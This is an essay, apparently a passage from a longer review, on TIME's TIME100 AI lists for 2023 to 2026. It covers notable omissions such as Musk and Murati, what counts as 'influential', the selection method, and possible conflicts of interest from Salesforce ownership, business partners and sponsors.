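Matthew Mayo, editor in chief of the data-science site KDnuggets, wrote *Time 100 AI* a day after the first list came out. Twitter users were already naming people TIME had missed. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, and Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former AI director, came up repeatedly.

Analytics India Magazine named nine people missing from the list, including Karpathy, and argued for most of them on technical grounds. David Silver led the DeepMind project whose program beat a top professional at the board game Go. Ian Goodfellow invented an early method of generating images. Ashish Vaswani helped create the transformer, but TIME chose two of his co-authors, Aidan Gomez and Noam Shazeer, whom Chow profiled as the heads of Cohere and Character.AI. Vaswani was then working on a startup he hadn't yet revealed. The editors seem to have cared more about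 what people were running in 2023 than about what they had discovered, which is defensible for a list of influential people.

That defense doesn't work for Mira Murati, another of the nine. She was OpenAI's chief technology officer and, by the magazine's account, had led the making and release of GPT-4. TIME left her out but included at least five of her colleagues.

A year later TIME (2024) added Murati, Karpathy and Daphne Koller, a computer scientist who was also among the nine. Chow wrote Murati's entry. The additions filled some of the worst gaps, but they aren't an admission of error. The editors wanted people who hadn't been on the first list, so they had good reason to pick the strongest names left over.

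The podcast CPROMPT called the absence of Emad Mostaque "glaring". Mostaque founded Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The complaint is fair by the standard that seems to have favored Gomez and Shazeer, since Mostaque ran a company with a famous product.

CPROMPT's broader case is much weaker. It objected that major AI systems failed to recognize more than half the names on the list. Chatbots learn about people from text, so this test mostly measures how much had already been written about each person, and a list that introduces readers to new people ought to do badly on it. CPROMPT also offered its own top ten, at least eight of whom were already on TIME's list.

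Mayo had disagreements with the list but didn't press them. He treated it as a snapshot of how the mainstream press sees AI and declined to endorse it as authoritative. That seems right, because the editors had 100 places and hundreds of nominations, so they were bound to leave out people with a good claim to a place.

### Musk's absence in 2024

Elon Musk was on the 2023 list, with an entry by Chow, but not on the 2024 list. *No 'Time' for Musk* (Herzlich, 2024), in the New York Post, described the resulting uproar on social media, where one user accused TIME of a "personal vendetta" against him. The 2024 cover showed 18 people from the list and prominently featured the actor Scarlett Johansson, who had accused OpenAI of using her voice for a chatbot without permission.

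The case for including Musk was strong. The Express Tribune (2024) pointed to xAI's chatbot Grok, its supercomputer Colossus, and a brain implant from his company Neuralink that had let a paralyzed patient use the internet. Neither article quotes a response from Musk.

The comparison with Johansson is the weakest part of the complaint, because she was only one of 100 people on the list and didn't take his place. In its press release, TIME (2024) grouped her with creative people who were questioning AI's influence on society or experimenting with AI. Her dispute with OpenAI raised the question of who controls a performer's voice, which matters to many people, but a single dispute is weak evidence that someone is among the 100 most influential people in AI.

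A TIME spokesperson told the Post that the list carried disclosures for companies backed by Salesforce's investment arm, but the article reports no explanation of Musk's absence. In his letter introducing the list, written before the uproar, TIME's editor in chief, Sam Jacobs, described AI moving "out of the lab and into the world". The Express Tribune quotes this as though it were the reason Musk was left out. It would be an odd reason, since Musk's cars and implants were already in use outside the lab.

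A better explanation for Musk's absence is that the editors wanted new names. They presented the 2024 list as "the best new additions" to their community, and 91 of the 100 people were new, which left nine places for anyone from 2023. The press release lists six people who returned: Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang, Yoshua Bengio, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, whom Analytics India Magazine had noted on the first list, also came back. That left room for at most one of the other people Chow profiled in 2023, a group that included Musk.

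This explains why Musk was likely to drop out, but not why the editors didn't make an exception for him. Suleyman, Sutskever and Leike had all changed jobs since the first list, and OpenAI's board had fired Altman and then taken him back. Huang, Amodei and Hassabis still had the same jobs, so the editors presumably kept them because they were too important to drop. Musk's case for inclusion had become stronger, since xAI was about two months old when the first list came out and had a chatbot and a supercomputer a year later. By the list's own standards, leaving him out looks like a misjudgment.

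Little evidence supports the idea that TIME has a vendetta against Musk. Its first AI issue included an exclusive extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of him. TIME (2025) brought him back for the third list, though few of that year's picks had appeared before. He is also on the 2026 list.

### What "influential" means

The State of AI (2026), a small news site, has made the most careful criticism of the list. It compares two people on the 2026 list, Liang Mong Song and Paris Hilton. Liang is co-chief executive of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, and his decisions limit what China can manufacture. Hilton is on the list because very many people hear what she says about AI. The site thinks both are worth writing about, but objects that a single heading hides the difference between them.

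The objection is sound, and TIME's four categories do little to answer it. TIME's 2026 list names Hock Tan of Broadcom as a Leader but Sanjay Mehrotra of Micron and Andrew Feldman of Cerebras as Innovators, though all three run chip companies. The State of AI itself makes the easy mistake of listing Mehrotra and Feldman as Leaders. The entries explain why each person matters, but many people will see only the list's title. The robot maker AgiBot and the image library Shutterstock announced their own honorees within hours of the list's publication.

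In his 2024 letter for TIME, Jacobs wrote that the purpose of mixing people in this way was to put people like Sundar Pichai and Meredith Whittaker "in dialogue". Pichai runs Google, and Whittaker is a former Google employee and critic of the company who is now president of the messaging app Signal. Jacobs spoke to both on the same day. Pichai described bringing AI to Google's billions of users as one of the company's biggest improvements in 20 years, while Whittaker was alarmed that so much of AI depends on the infrastructure and decisions of a few big companies.

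The mixture is a strength for that purpose, because a list of chip makers and laboratory heads would leave out most of the people who object to their work. Company heads are also a minority on both lists. The American Bazaar (2023) counted 43 chief executives, founders and co-founders on the first, and TIME counted 40 on the second.

The AI critics on the list have also become more powerful. The State of AI describes the skeptics of 2023 as researchers worrying in public. The 2026 list includes Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO union federation, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who told TIME that "we have to stop the development of superintelligence".

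But separate entries create little dialogue. Gomez's entry, for example, includes no reply to his dismissal of existential risk, so readers have to find another entry to learn why anyone disagrees. If the editors want company heads and their critics to engage with each other, the simplest way would be to include a critic's reply in the same entry.

The State of AI also criticizes the selection method. When editors ask established figures for recommendations, they partly measure whom the field wants recognized, and that recognition comes well after the work. TIME made this problem slightly worse in 2024 by consulting people from the previous list.

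The evidence for a bias toward famous names is mixed, though. Karpathy missed the first list despite being very well known among programmers, and CPROMPT complained that too many of the names were obscure. The method is most likely to miss people whom nobody prominent has noticed yet. TIME's reporters could find some of these people on their own, but the published accounts of the selection don't show how often they do.

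### Ownership, partners and sponsors

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, and his wife, Lynne, own TIME. In his letter for the first list, Jacobs wrote that the couple and Salesforce had both invested in AI companies, and that TIME had disclosed these investments "where relevant". Salesforce's investments include Anthropic, Cohere and Together AI, according to Fortune (2024), and TIME's *Clara Shih* also lists Hugging Face. Herzlich calls Salesforce a major investor in OpenAI, but the Shih entry describes OpenAI only as a partner.

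The heads of Anthropic, Cohere and Hugging Face were all on the TIME list of 2023. Anthropic, at least, would be on almost anyone's list, so its presence tells us very little about the Benioffs' influence. The Salesforce executives are a harder case. TIME has chosen at least one in each of three years:

| Year | Executive | Role at Salesforce | Writer of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Clara Shih | Chief executive of Salesforce AI | Issie Lapowsky |
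| 2024 | Silvio Savarese | Chief scientist | Katharine Gammon |
| 2025 | Adam Evans | Head of Salesforce AI | Gabriela Riccardi |

Shih's entry notes in parentheses that Benioff owns TIME, and Savarese's ends with a similar disclosure. Both entries describe Salesforce's products favorably and quote nobody outside the company, but Chow's entry on Gomez has no critic in it either, so this is weak evidence of special treatment. Salesforce also had 150,000 corporate customers in 2023, so its AI products could plausibly affect a lot of workplaces. Still, three Salesforce executives in three years is enough to make a reader wonder whether Benioff's ownership affected the choices, and the disclosures can't settle that. No Salesforce executive is among the Leaders or Innovators of 2026.

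Chow's entry on Gomez carries a disclosure too. In 2023 Chow also profiled Richard Socher, the founder of the search company You.com. Socher sold an earlier startup to Salesforce in 2016 and became Salesforce's chief scientist, according to the World Economic Forum's *Richard Socher*. The policy Jacobs described covers investments, so it wouldn't require TIME to mention this past job. It probably should cover such jobs, since readers may care about the connection whether or not TIME's owner still has money at stake.

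TIME also does business with companies it covers. In the 2025 letter, TIME said partnerships with companies like OpenAI had helped make it one of the most cited sources on platforms such as ChatGPT. It had also launched AI audio briefings with Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI. That year's list included Altman and Alexandr Wang, Scale AI's founder, who had moved to Meta. Both men had been on the first list, before TIME announced either partnership, so the deals can't explain why the editors first chose them, though they do give TIME a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

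Sponsors pay for a dinner connected with the list. In 2024 they were Northern Data and the information-technology company Cognizant. In 2025 they were PepsiCo, Cognizant, the investment firm General Catalyst and the chip company Qualcomm, according to TIME (2025). The chief executives of Cognizant and Qualcomm were both Leaders on that year's list, in entries written by Chow's colleagues. In 2026 Deloitte is the main sponsor, with Booking.com and Cognizant as partners, and none of their chief executives is among the Leaders or Innovators.

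The overlap in 2025 doesn't prove that anyone bought a place, though it looks bad. A company with a large AI business has reason to sponsor an AI dinner, and its chief executive is also a plausible candidate for the list. The State of AI reports no sign that sponsors affect who gets named. No evidence has emerged that the Benioffs, TIME's partners or its sponsors influenced any selection. But TIME doesn't publish its nominations or the reasons for its final choices, so outsiders would have trouble detecting any such influence.

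The State of AI's own concern is that TIME has built a business around bringing the AI industry together, and that the list supplies the guests. The speakers announced for the 2026 dinner include the chief executives of Deloitte Consulting, Booking Holdings and Cognizant, alongside people from the list. Those announced for the 2024 dinner included Chinasa T. Okolo and Willonius Hatcher, both of whom Chow profiled for that year's list.

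Benioff's company has benefited from the list more directly. In September 2024 TIME moderated talks at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. The speakers included Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, a company Salesforce has invested in. TIME also planned to hand out a special print edition of the TIME100 AI there. Readers can't learn from a disclosure inside an individual entry that the list was helping to promote the owner's conference.
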